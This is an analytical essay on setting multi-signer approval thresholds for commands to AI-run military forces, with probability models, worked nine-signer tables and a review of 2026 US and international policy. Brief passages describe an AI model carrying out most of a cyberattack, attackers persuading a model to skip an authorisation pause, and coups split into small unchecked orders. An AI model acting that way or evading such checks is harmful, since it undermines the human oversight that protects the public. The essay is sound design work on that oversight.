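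| Cost ratio, R | The two frequencies, plus a value placed on each harm | Partly a value judgement, so no data can settle it | A factor of 1,000 or more |
| Reporting rate, *r* | Whistle-blowing cases, staged approaches | Poorly, because quiet refusals leave no record | Anywhere from near 0 to near 1 |
| Time between replacements of signers or keys, *T* | The government's own rules | Well, because the government sets it | Little on paper, but years if appointments stall |

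### How likely officials are to go along

The corruption probability applies once somebody has submitted an improper command, but most records show only how many people did something wrong in an ordinary year.

Spy cases show how misleading such records can be. Roughly 200 Americans are publicly known to have spied for other countries, or tried to, between the late 1940s and the mid-2010s, when millions of people held security clearances. That is on the order of one known case per million cleared people per year. If *c* were one in a million, a four-of-seven rule would have an A of about one in 30 billion trillion, which is not credible. The count leaves out spies who were never caught, and hardly any cleared people ever had an opportunity to help a coup.

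Removals from nuclear work are a little closer to the problem. The US Department of Energy ran an extra vetting programme for people who had access to bomb-grade material or held other especially sensitive jobs. Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001) covers removals from 1992 to 2000. Generally fewer than 5% of each year's removals involved doubts about someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most removals were for administrative reasons, such as retirement or late paperwork.

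That 5% is a share of removals, so it isn't an estimate of *c*. If one participant in ten left each year (an invented figure), fewer than one in 200 would have left over doubts about reliability. For the military's own nuclear staff, *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by the US Congress's auditors (GAO), lists how many people each service had certified for nuclear duty at the end of 2016. Combining such totals with removal records would give a yearly rate of detected unreliability, but much of that unreliability would have nothing to do with joining a plot.

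Evidence from actual plots gives far higher numbers. In Peru, Montesinos bribed 17 of the 69 opposition members of Congress he could choose from (25%), and others might have accepted if he had needed them. With a *c* of 25%, four-of-seven has an A of one in 14.

The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 was an even worse case, because the committee that announced the takeover included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence and interior ministers and the chairman of the KGB. If the Soviet Union had required approval from four of seven people (those five, the foreign minister and Gorbachev), the plotters would have had five approvals, one more than they needed.

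These two cases overstate what a randomly chosen official would do, because people attempt coups when they expect support. But A also describes what happens once somebody makes an attempt, so a designer should give such cases more weight than years without one. A *c* of 2% looks very optimistic for a panel drawn from one leader's cabinet. It is easier to defend for signers appointed by several independent institutions, though nobody has measured *c* for them either.

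### Turning a yearly rate into a probability

Suppose sound signers become corrupt at a steady rate of λ per year, and that vetting every *T* years finds and replaces all the corrupt ones. Over a very short time d*t*, a sound signer stays sound with probability 1 − λd*t*. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole interval gives e^(−λ*T*), so just before the next vetting

*c* = 1 − e^(−λ*T*).

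When λ*T* is small, this is very nearly λ*T*. With a rate of 2% a year, four-of-seven gives these results:

| Time between vettings | *c* just before vetting | A, about one in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5% | 47 million |
| 1 year | 2.0% | 195,000 |
| 3 years | 5.8% | 2,900 |
| 5 years | 9.5% | 440 |

The average *c* over the interval is about half the value in the table. The table's value is safer to use, because plotters can wait until just before the next vetting.

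Real vetting misses some corrupt signers. If each yearly check catches only half of them, the rest accumulate, and *c* settles at 3.9% before each check instead of 2.0%, which makes A 14 times higher. Different checks also happen at different intervals. The Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* describes the department's Human Reliability Program, in which recertification involves a supervisor's review, drug and alcohol results and an interview with a psychologist, but a psychological test is compulsory only every third year. *T* should therefore be the interval between checks that could catch a plotter, which a drug test probably couldn't.

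The same formula works for stolen keys, with λ as the rate of theft and *T* as the time between key changes. Changing a key has an advantage over vetting because it makes the stolen copy useless even if nobody noticed the theft. Changing the key doesn't help if the thief can still access the device and copy the new one.

### Measuring absence with contact drills

Unavailability is much easier to measure. A government can contact its signers at random times, ask for a test approval and record how long each takes to answer. A signer's *u* is the share of these tests in which no valid approval arrives within the response window.

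If a signer misses 5 of 50 drills, the estimate of that signer's *u* is 10%. But with only 50 drills, the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 3% to 22%. Four-of-seven would block one proper command in 26,000 if all seven signers had a *u* at the bottom of that range, and one in 22 if they were all at the top.

If the seven signers together miss 35 of 350 drills, pooling their records narrows the interval to about 7% to 14%, and B lies between one in 1,400 and one in 106. This assumes that the signers are equally likely to miss a drill and that they miss drills independently. Contacting all seven at the same moment would test whether the misses are independent, because it would show how often four signers are missing at once.

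One set of drills can also cover several response windows. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, explains why this matters in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). A decision to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an incoming attack may leave only minutes, while in other crises leaders may have days or weeks. Suppose the drills gave these results, which are invented:

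| Response window | Signers who miss it (*u*) | Commands blocked under 4 of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40% | 29% |
| 1 hour | 10% | 0.27% |
| 1 day | 1% | 0.00003% |

A panel that almost never fails with a day's notice would be close to useless with five minutes' notice. So a government needs to know what share of its commands falls in each time window. A single average *u* would hide the difference between them.

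Ordinary turnover can matter more than mortality in estimating how often a signer's seat is empty. A sixty-year-old man in a rich country has roughly a 1% chance of dying within a year. If replacing a dead signer takes six months, deaths leave the seat empty about 0.5% of the time. If ministers last two years on average and each appointment takes a month, turnover leaves the seat empty 4% of the time.

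A more serious limitation of drills is that they happen in conditions the government chooses, usually with working telephones and nobody hunting the signers. They measure routine absence, so a designer has to add the effects of war, arrest and cut communications separately. A drill can partly test the effect of cut communications by shutting down the main network and seeing who can still answer.

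### What a clean record proves

A government may have run its panel for years without finding a corrupt signer. The *rule of three* gives the highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible. If each trial has an independent failure probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *N* trials is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N*, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. So after *N* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about

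3/*N*.

Seven signers over ten years provide 70 signer-years of data. Even if none of them is corrupted in that time, the yearly corruption rate per signer could still be 3/70, or about 4%, which is twice the figure in the running example. To support a claim that the rate is below 2%, this panel would need 150 signer-years without a corruption, which would take about 21 years. A claim that the rate is below one in a thousand would take more than 400 years.

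Larger groups provide evidence faster. Abrams, a Stanford physician who studied the reliability of nuclear weapons handlers, reported in 1991 that 1,024 of about 5,000 servicemen at the Bangor submarine base were certified for nuclear duty. If a group that size went a year without a disloyal act, the true yearly rate could still be one in 340.

No one could confirm the final result directly either. To show that A was below one in 190,000, a government would need to test about 570,000 realistic improper commands and have none get through.

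Even a long clean record is little help in estimating *c* if nobody tried to corrupt the signers. A government could collect better evidence by sending undercover officers to offer signers bribes, with proper legal oversight, as anti-corruption investigators sometimes do. These tests would also give an estimate of the reporting rate *r*. If 8 of 20 signers reported the approach, the estimate would be 40%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 64%. In the earlier model with a large pool of signers, where each has a 20% chance of accepting, the chance of capturing four signers is 7% at the low end of that interval and 0.3% at the high end. However, signers who suspect a test will report more often than they would in a real plot, so both chances of capture are probably underestimates.

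The rule of three also applies to R, which depends on how often people submit improper commands. A democracy that has gone 75 years without a coup attempt could have a rate as high as 4% a year, or one attempt in 25 years. Adding the records of similar democracies would lower that limit. But Forethought argues that AI forces could make coups easier. If they do, attempts may become more common, and the old record would then understate R.

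### A small risk per command and many commands

If each of *N* improper commands has an independent chance A of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − A)ᴺ, which is close to 1 − e^(−*N*A) when A is small.

Suppose a government issues 100 commands a year and one in a thousand is improper, perhaps because an AI system has proposed an unlawful operation. Each signer has a 6.9% chance of approving an improper command, as in the earlier example that combined corruption with a 5% error probability. A four-of-seven threshold lets through one in 1,500 improper commands, so the chance of a wrongful approval in a year is about one in 15,000.

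Suppose AI systems generate 1,000 requests a day. If the proportions stay the same, the panel sees 365 improper commands a year, and the chance that at least one gets through is 22%. With *u* at 10%, the panel would also block about 1,000 of the year's proper commands, compared with one every three or four years in the earlier example.

This multiplication works for honest mistakes, because a signer who catches one false document may miss the next, but it doesn't work for lasting corruption. If no more than three of the seven signers are corrupt this year and the others make no mistakes, submitting the same command a hundred times won't produce a fourth approval. The plotters get a new chance only when a signer changes sides or the panel changes. But once four signers are corrupt, every improper command goes through until the next vetting. A designer should therefore count mistakes per command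 and corruption per vetting interval.

The signers' time also limits how many commands the panel can handle. A signer who spends three minutes on each command can judge 160 in an eight-hour day. Seven signers can make 1,120 judgements, and each command needs at least four, so the limit is 280 commands a day. With 1,000 requests a day, signers could spend less than a minute on each, and the error probability would no longer be 5%.

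### What changes when the commands go to AI systems

The mismatch in speed can be far larger. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Burak Oktenli imagines autonomous agents that make hundreds of small decisions a minute. Even at 100 a minute, one agent would use up the panel's daily capacity in under three minutes. Oktenli also describes a real cyberattack, disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI model did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations and people took part at only a few points.

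A government could not require four approvals for every step of such an operation, so it has to decide what counts as a command. Requiring approval only for the last step may come too late. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that by the time an AI system asks permission for a strike, its earlier choices about positioning forces and ranking targets may already have narrowed the human's options. Oktenli adds that a series of harmless-looking steps can produce serious harm, which a check on each step would miss. Plotters could exploit this by breaking a coup into orders too small to need approval.

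Signers could instead approve whole missions, with limits on the AI's location, duration of action, targets and use of force. This makes commands rarer and gives signers time to read them. But each wrongful approval does more harm, because it covers everything the AI does within those limits. Annett and Giordano would go further and build the commander's intentions into the software to guide every automated decision. Changes to the software would then be a kind of command too, and it would be important for the threshold rule to protect them.

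Oktenli proposes that an AI system pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation doesn't arrive within a set time. A mechanism outside the AI model would enforce the pause, so an attacker couldn't persuade the model to skip it. In the terms used here, the pause is the response window, and a late approval produces a blocked command. If the AI instead went ahead unless enough signers objected, plotters could get an improper command through by cutting off the signers' communications.

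An AI system, device or authentication service that all the signers depend on is another shared cause of failure, so it sets a minimum for both failure probabilities. If an authentication service is down 0.1% of the time and each outage outlasts the response window, B can't fall below one in 1,000. If plotters who submit an improper command have a one-in-10,000 chance of controlling the service, A can't fall below one in 10,000, which is 19 times the four-of-seven figure for independent signers. Operators can estimate the outage rate from logs, but the chance that plotters control the service is much harder to estimate, because an operator may go years without a serious break-in and then suffer one that compromises everything.

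Records of fraud from before deepfakes and language models may also understate the risk that signers will be deceived. Forging a convincing phone call from a president used to take a skilled impersonator, and misleading seven officials meant preparing seven separate approaches. Shanahan warns that adversaries could use deepfake audio or video to fabricate statements by political and military leaders, and language models to produce tailored disinformation, including false military communications. An attacker can now prepare a different false story for each signer with little extra work, which makes it more likely that one campaign reaches the whole panel and that each signer believes it.

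The harm also depends on what the AI systems can do. If AI forces are a minor part of the army, an improper command to them might have a 1% chance of producing a successful coup. If they later make up most of the army, the chance might be 50%, which would make R 50 times higher. By Sah's formula, this adds about 0.64 to the unrounded threshold in the running example. If R started at 1,000, that changes the best rule from four-of-seven to five-of-seven. So the right threshold can change with a new generation of AI systems, even if the signers haven't changed.

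### What governments had published by late 2026

American policy on autonomous weapons comes mainly from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. According to the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive sets no number for that phrase. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, since the right level of judgement varies with the circumstances. These include the time available, which a threshold model would treat as the response window.

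The directive does contain something like a unanimous rule. Three senior officials must approve certain types of autonomous weapon before development starts, and three must approve again before the military fields them. But the rule doesn't cover the orders that commanders later give these weapons.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The deadline fell in early September, but no updated version appears to have been made public by early December. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, steerable and controllable and that respects the chain of command, but it gives no number of approvers and no acceptable probability of failure. It also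 ordered a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

The memorandum would also remove one possible obstacle to an improper command. It tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use. A supplier with that power is in effect an extra signer with a veto. It could stop an improper command but also block a proper one in wartime, which is the risk the memorandum addresses. The memorandum gives no estimate of how likely either outcome is.

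Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes more detailed rules in a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and record how they select targets. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The article reports no minimum number of people who must approve an order.

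Requiring human approval is different from setting how many people must approve. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US president alone can order their use, which satisfies the agreement. But this is a one-of-one rule, so the chance of wrongful approval is the chance that one person wrongly approves.

America's allies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, compares several official wordings. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. A designer can't tell from either phrase whether one approval is enough.

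An international treaty is unlikely to settle the question soon. The Straits Times reported in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) that a UN conference in Geneva on conventional weapons ran past its deadline in November 2026 while negotiators considered a non-binding deal. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. Because the conference works by consensus, one state can hold up all the others, as one signer can under a unanimous rule.

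A minor part of the Senate bill may be the most useful proposal for anyone building a threshold model. It would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An approval panel could keep similar records by mixing fake improper orders in with the real ones, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to test their staff. Near misses are far more common than failures, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose seven signers each approve 5% of the fake orders. If their mistakes are independent, 1,000 fake orders should produce about 41 with exactly two approvals and four with exactly three. If their mistakes follow the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1, the numbers should be about 53 and 17. A government could therefore learn something about how mistakes cluster before any fake order reached four approvals, though it would learn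 much less about whether the same people would join a coup.

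## A worked choice with uncertain numbers

Suppose a government must set the rule for deploying AI-run forces inside its own country. It has nine signers: three ministers, three members of parliament and three judges.

Signers from one institution share a building, a staff and often a patron, so the model allows for whole institutions failing at once. Each institution has a 1% chance of being captured by the plotters, in which case all three of its signers approve the improper command. Each signer outside a captured institution has a 1% chance of being individually corrupt. Each institution also has a 2% chance of losing contact, which makes all three of its signers unavailable, and each signer in an institution still in contact has a 5% chance of being unavailable. The figures are invented, and the model assumes that institutions fail independently of one another.

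### Splitting the calculation by institution

The binomial formula doesn't apply directly to the nine signers, because colleagues fail together. But once the number of captured institutions is fixed, the remaining signers are independent. We can therefore condition on that number, which means calculating the chance of wrongful approval for each possible value and averaging the results, weighted by how likely each value is.

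| Captured institutions | Probability | Approvals plotters already have | Signers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970299 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.029403 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.000297 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 9 | 0 |

Take five-of-nine. If the plotters hold no institution, they need five individually corrupt signers out of nine, which has a probability of 0.000000012. If they hold one, they need two more out of six, which has a probability of 0.00146. If they hold two or three, they already have enough. Therefore

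A(5) = 0.970299 × 0.000000012 + 0.029403 × 0.00146 + 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.00034.

Here are the contributions for each threshold:

| Rule | No institution captured | One captured | Two or three captured | A, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 0.0000012 | 0.0017 | 0.00030 | 0.0020 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.00000001 | 0.000043 | 0.00030 | 0.00034 |
| 6 of 9 | almost 0 | 0.0000006 | 0.00030 | 0.00030 |
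| 7 of 9 | almost 0 | 0.000000004 | 0.0000098 | 0.0000098 |

Blocked commands work the same way. Under a five-of-nine rule, a command can still pass with four signers absent. If one institution has lost contact, its three signers are absent, and two more absences among the other six block the command.

| Rule | No institution out of contact | One out of contact | Two or three out of contact | B, total |
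|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 0.0000011 | 0.00013 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.000031 | 0.0019 | 0.0012 | 0.0031 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.00060 | 0.015 | 0.0012 | 0.017 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0079 | 0.058 | 0.0012 | 0.067 |

### Why a sixth signature adds so little

Raising the threshold from five approvals to six cuts the chance of wrongful approval by only an eighth, while raising it from six to seven cuts it by a factor of 30. This is because two captured institutions can supply at most six approvals. To get a seventh, plotters need a corrupt signer in the third institution, and the chance of finding one there is about 3%.

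The same step appears in a count that uses no probabilities. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) study panels of AI agents and other reviewers who may rely on the same data. They show that if one cause can reach at most *r* reviewers, it takes at least *m*/*r* causes, rounded up, to reach *m* of them. With *r* = 3, two causes can be enough to defeat a threshold of four, five or six, while a threshold of seven takes at least three. The smooth curves in *m*/*n* that Ray and Saraswathi use have no such step.

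The number of causes needed to defeat a threshold can be overestimated if the list of causes omits a shared one. Defeating the Ronin Network's five-of-nine rule appeared to take two causes, because Sky Mavis ran only four of the validators. An old permission, which thieves used in 2022, reduced that to one. He and Yu prove that finding an overlooked shared cause can never raise the number of causes needed, and neither can adding reviewers while the threshold stays fixed. According to Sky Mavis' *Back to Building*, the company responded to the theft partly by adding validators, with a long-term goal of more than 100. By He and Yu's result, adding validators can raise the number of causes needed only if the threshold rises too.

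### Choosing a threshold, with and without independence

The expected loss is R × A + B, as before. Six-of-nine beats five-of-nine only if R is above about 330, and it beats seven-of-nine only if R is below about 170. No value of R meets both conditions, so with these inputs six-of-nine is never the best threshold. Seven-of-nine beats five-of-nine if R is above about 190.

A designer who ignored the institutions would reach a different answer. Counting both routes, each signer has a 1.99% chance of approving an improper command and a 6.9% chance of being unavailable for a proper one. Putting those totals into Sah's formula, which assumes independence, gives the last column:

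| Best threshold | Range of R, failures grouped by institution | Range of R, independent signers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 0.04 to 1.1 | 0.012 to 8.3 |
| 5 of 9 | 1.1 to 190 | 8.3 to 5,500 |
| 6 of 9 | never | 5,500 to 3.7 million |
| 7 of 9 | 190 to 6,800 | 3.7 million to 2.4 billion |
| 8 of 9 | 6,800 to 3.2 million | above 2.4 billion |

At R = 1,000, a designer who assumes independence picks five-of-nine and expects a loss of 0.0005. If failures actually cluster by institution, the expected loss is 0.34, compared with 0.077 for seven-of-nine. At the earlier price of $100 million a year for a loss of 1, choosing five-of-nine instead of seven-of-nine costs about $27 million a year.

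Measuring the correlation between signers would not have been enough to prevent the mistake. Two signers from the same institution have a correlation of about 0.5, and two from different institutions are uncorrelated. The average over all pairs is 0.12, which does not show the jump between six and seven.

### Counting institutions as well as signers

If institutions are the main danger, the rule can set requirements by institution. One alternative to five-of-nine requires two approvals from each of at least two institutions. An alternative to seven-of-nine requires only six approvals, including at least one from every institution.

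| Rule | A | B | Loss at R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.00034 | 0.0031 | 0.34 |
| Two approvals from each of two institutions | 0.00032 | 0.0022 | 0.32 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0000098 | 0.067 | 0.077 |
| 6 of 9, with at least one from each institution | 0.000010 | 0.060 | 0.070 |

The first alternative is better than five-of-nine on both measures, so five-of-nine is *dominated*, meaning that no value of R could justify it. Plotters who hold one institution can complete a five-of-nine approval with any of the 15 pairs among the other six signers. Under the alternative, both members of the pair must come from the same institution, which leaves six pairs. Blocked commands are rarer under the alternative for the same reason.

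The alternative has this advantage only because signers fail in groups. If all nine signers failed independently with the same total failure probabilities, the alternative would let through 11 times as many improper commands as five-of-nine and would also block more proper ones.

The second alternative does better than seven-of-nine at R = 1,000. Both rules stop plotters who control two institutions and no one in the third, and both fail when a whole institution is out of contact. But seven-of-nine fails whenever any three signers are absent, while the alternative still works with three absent unless all three belong to the same institution. Under both rules, an institution can veto a command if its three signers all refuse. If a government removes this veto, two captured institutions can deploy the forces.

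### Changing one input at a time

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs and seeing whether the decision changes. The next table shows the effect of dividing and multiplying each input by three while holding the others fixed. It covers only ordinary thresholds, and the starting choice is seven-of-nine.

| Input | Starting value | Best threshold at a third of it | Best threshold at three times it |
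|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of a whole institution | 1% | **6 of 9** | **8 of 9** |
| Corruption of each remaining signer | 1% | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Loss of contact with a whole institution | 2% | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Unavailability of each remaining signer | 5% | **8 of 9** | 7 of 9 |
| Cost ratio, R | 1,000 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The change in the fourth row is practically a tie, because eight-of-nine is better by only half a percent. The probability of institutional capture is the input that matters. If it is 3%, seven-of-nine has a loss of 0.17, slightly more than the best threshold's 0.15, but five-of-nine has a loss of 2.8, nearly three times the loss from having no AI force at all. If it is only a third of 1%, seven-of-nine has a loss 0.017 higher than the best threshold's. Setting the threshold too high therefore adds much less loss here than setting it too low.

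The earlier claim that six-of-nine is never the best threshold is fragile, because it is best for some range of R in three of the eight cases where a probability changes. The claim that five-of-nine is dominated holds in all eight.

Changing one input at a time can miss the effects of changing several together. It also doesn't test the model's structure. For example, if all three institutions use the same messaging service, a single cause could affect all nine signers, and no adjustment to the five numbers would reveal that.

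### Preparing for the worst case

A designer who can give only a range for each probability can choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case loss. This is called a *minimax* choice. Kouikoglou and Phillis (1993), in *Minimax design of two‐state k‐out‐of‐n systems*, apply it to systems that, like the relays described earlier, can fail in either of two states with uncertain probabilities. The problem is like a game in which the designer picks the threshold and an opponent then picks the most damaging probabilities. Kouikoglou and Phillis look for a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither player could improve on alone. In their example, the resulting design was robust to uncertainty about the inputs.

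In the nine-signer case, let each of the four probabilities lie anywhere between a third and three times its starting value, and keep R at 1,000. The opponent's choice is then easy, because raising any failure probability raises the loss. With all four at the top of their ranges, the losses are:

| Rule | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 3.75 |
| 6 of 9 | 2.83 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.543 |
| 8 of 9 | 0.536 |
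| 9 of 9 | 0.83 |

Eight-of-nine wins by about 1%, but the method compares only worst cases, and eight-of-nine does badly if plots turn out to be rare and absences common. A related method compares *regret*, the amount by which a rule is worse than the best threshold for the true inputs. The largest regret is 0.22 for seven-of-nine and 0.42 for eight-of-nine, so this method favours seven-of-nine. *On the optimal redundancy allocation for multi-state series–parallel systems under epistemic uncertainty* also considers both ends of the range, seeking designs that raise a system's worst-case and best-case availability together, within a budget.

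Whoever sets the ranges strongly influences a worst-case choice. If the range for the probability of capturing an institution went up to 100%, no threshold would be acceptable. A government that uses the method should therefore have to justify the upper limits of its ranges.

### Averaging, and how ignorance creates correlation

The other common approach is to give each possible value of an input a weight, calculate the loss for each value and take the weighted average. Averaging the input first and calculating the loss once takes less work, but the answer is too low.

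Suppose the 1% for individual corruption stands for two possibilities. There is an even chance that every signer's *c* is 0.1% and an even chance that every signer's *c* is 1.9%. If *c* were known to be 1%, two given signers would both be corrupt with probability 0.0001. Averaging the two possibilities gives

½ × 0.001² + ½ × 0.019² = 0.00018.

For four given signers, the averaged result is 6.5 times the simple one. The signers' corruption is independent whichever value is true, but uncertainty about the value makes it correlated, as in the beta-binomial model.

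Nuclear engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. NRC guidance gives the example of two valves whose failure probability, *X*, is estimated from the same data. The average chance that both fail is the average of *X*², which equals the square of the average of *X* plus its variance. The error from leaving out the variance grows as the estimate becomes more uncertain, and it is larger when more than two parts must fail together. The NRC warns against confusing this effect with failures that share a physical cause. A model needs to include both effects separately.

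In reactor studies the effect is usually small. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, gives two reasons: many different kinds of failure contribute to total risk, and plant-specific data reduce the number of parts that share an estimate. Neither reason applies much here, because a wrongful approval needs several failures of the same kind and the government has one uncertain figure for all its institutions.

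Suppose the chance of capturing an institution is equally likely to be a third of 1%, 1% or 3%. The average is 1.4%. Using that average to calculate A for seven-of-nine gives 0.000021, but calculating A for each of the three chances and averaging the results gives 0.000039, nine tenths of which comes from the 3% case. At R = 1,000, the averaged loss is 1.06 for five-of-nine, 0.105 for seven-of-nine and 0.135 for eight-of-nine. So seven-of-nine is still the best threshold, and five-of-nine is now slightly worse than having no force.

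Averages like these can also be used to estimate the value of better evidence. If the government knew which of the three values was true, it could choose six-, seven- or eight-of-nine accordingly and cut the average loss by 0.012, or about $1.2 million a year at the earlier prices. Learning individual unavailability that precisely would be worth about $12,000 a year. Learning either of the other two probabilities that precisely would be worth nothing, because the choice would stay the same.

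The weakness of averaging is that somebody has to choose the weights. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, show how much this matters when joint failures are rare. In their example, engineers have records of 36 failures in a system with four components. One component failed in 35 of them, and two failed in the other. To estimate how often all four fail together, which has never happened, the engineers combine the records with a prior estimate:

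(number of such failures + *s* × prior estimate) / (total failures + *s*),

where *s* is the number of observed failures that the prior estimate counts for. With a prior of 0.5% and an *s* of 10, all four components fail in about one failure in 920. If the engineers instead begin by treating failures of one, two, three and four components as equally likely, with an *s* of 4, the answer is one in 40. Both use the same records.

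Troffaes and colleagues call this variation somewhat alarming. They recommend running the calculation with a set of priors, with *s* anywhere between 1 and 10, and reporting the highest and lowest results. For the 0.5% prior, varying *s* alone gives answers between one in 7,400 and one in 920. A government with no record of a captured institution would face the same problem, so it should average with several sets of weights and check whether the choice stays the same.

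### The procedure step by step

The NRC's guidance for reactor studies covers what a study leaves out, how uncertain its parameters are, and which of several models might be right. The steps below address the same three questions for an approval panel.

1. Define the commands that the rule covers, the response window and what counts as improper.
2. List what the signers share, such as employers, patrons, buildings, devices and sources of information, and record which signers each shared cause could reach.
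3. For each candidate rule, count the fewest causes that could produce a wrongful approval. Reject any rule that a single cause can defeat, or remove the cause.
4. Give every probability a range, and write down the evidence for it.
5. Calculate A and B by splitting the problem according to which groups have failed.
6. Find the range of R in which each rule is best. Include rules that require approvals from different institutions, and drop any rule that another beats on both measures.
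7. Estimate a range for R and pick a provisional rule.
8. Change each input across its range, then try a different model of how failures cluster. Note every change that alters the choice.
9. Compare the provisional rule with the worst-case choice and with the averages under several sets of weights.
10. Allow for causes missing from the list. At R = 1,000, seven-of-nine has a loss of 0.077, against 1 for having no AI force. If an unlisted cause gets more than about one improper command in 1,100 through, whatever the threshold, the force isn't worth having.
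11. Measure the input that most affects the choice, and repeat the calculation when new evidence arrives or the signers, institutions or AI systems change.

### The objection that invented numbers mislead

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue against basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI causes a human catastrophe. They object that "pseudo-quantification" makes speculation look like knowledge. The same objection can be made to the nine-signer case. Seizures of power are rare, they depend on human choices, and nobody can check whether an institution's chance of capture is 1%. An official could cite the table's 0.0000098 to silence critics, claiming that the rule fails less than once in 100,000 attempts.

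*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends explicit probabilities as one tool alongside scenario planning and qualitative predictions. It argues that they make forecasters accountable, because others can track who turns out to be right. That argument is weak here because a panel might go decades without a serious plot, and forecasts of 1% and 3% would look equally good throughout.

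A better defence is that the most useful results don't depend on the 1% being accurate. Five-of-nine did worse on both measures than a rule that counts institutions, even when each probability tripled or fell by two thirds. A critic who rejects every number in the example can still see why by counting the pairs of signers that plotters would need. The calculation also shows which evidence to collect first. More contact drills for individual signers would hardly affect the choice, but finding out how easily one person could replace or pressure a whole institution's signers might move the threshold from six to eight.

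Neither result supports announcing a failure rate of one in 100,000. A government that publishes its model should also publish the ranges and the rejected rules, so that critics can enter their own figures and see whether the choice changes.
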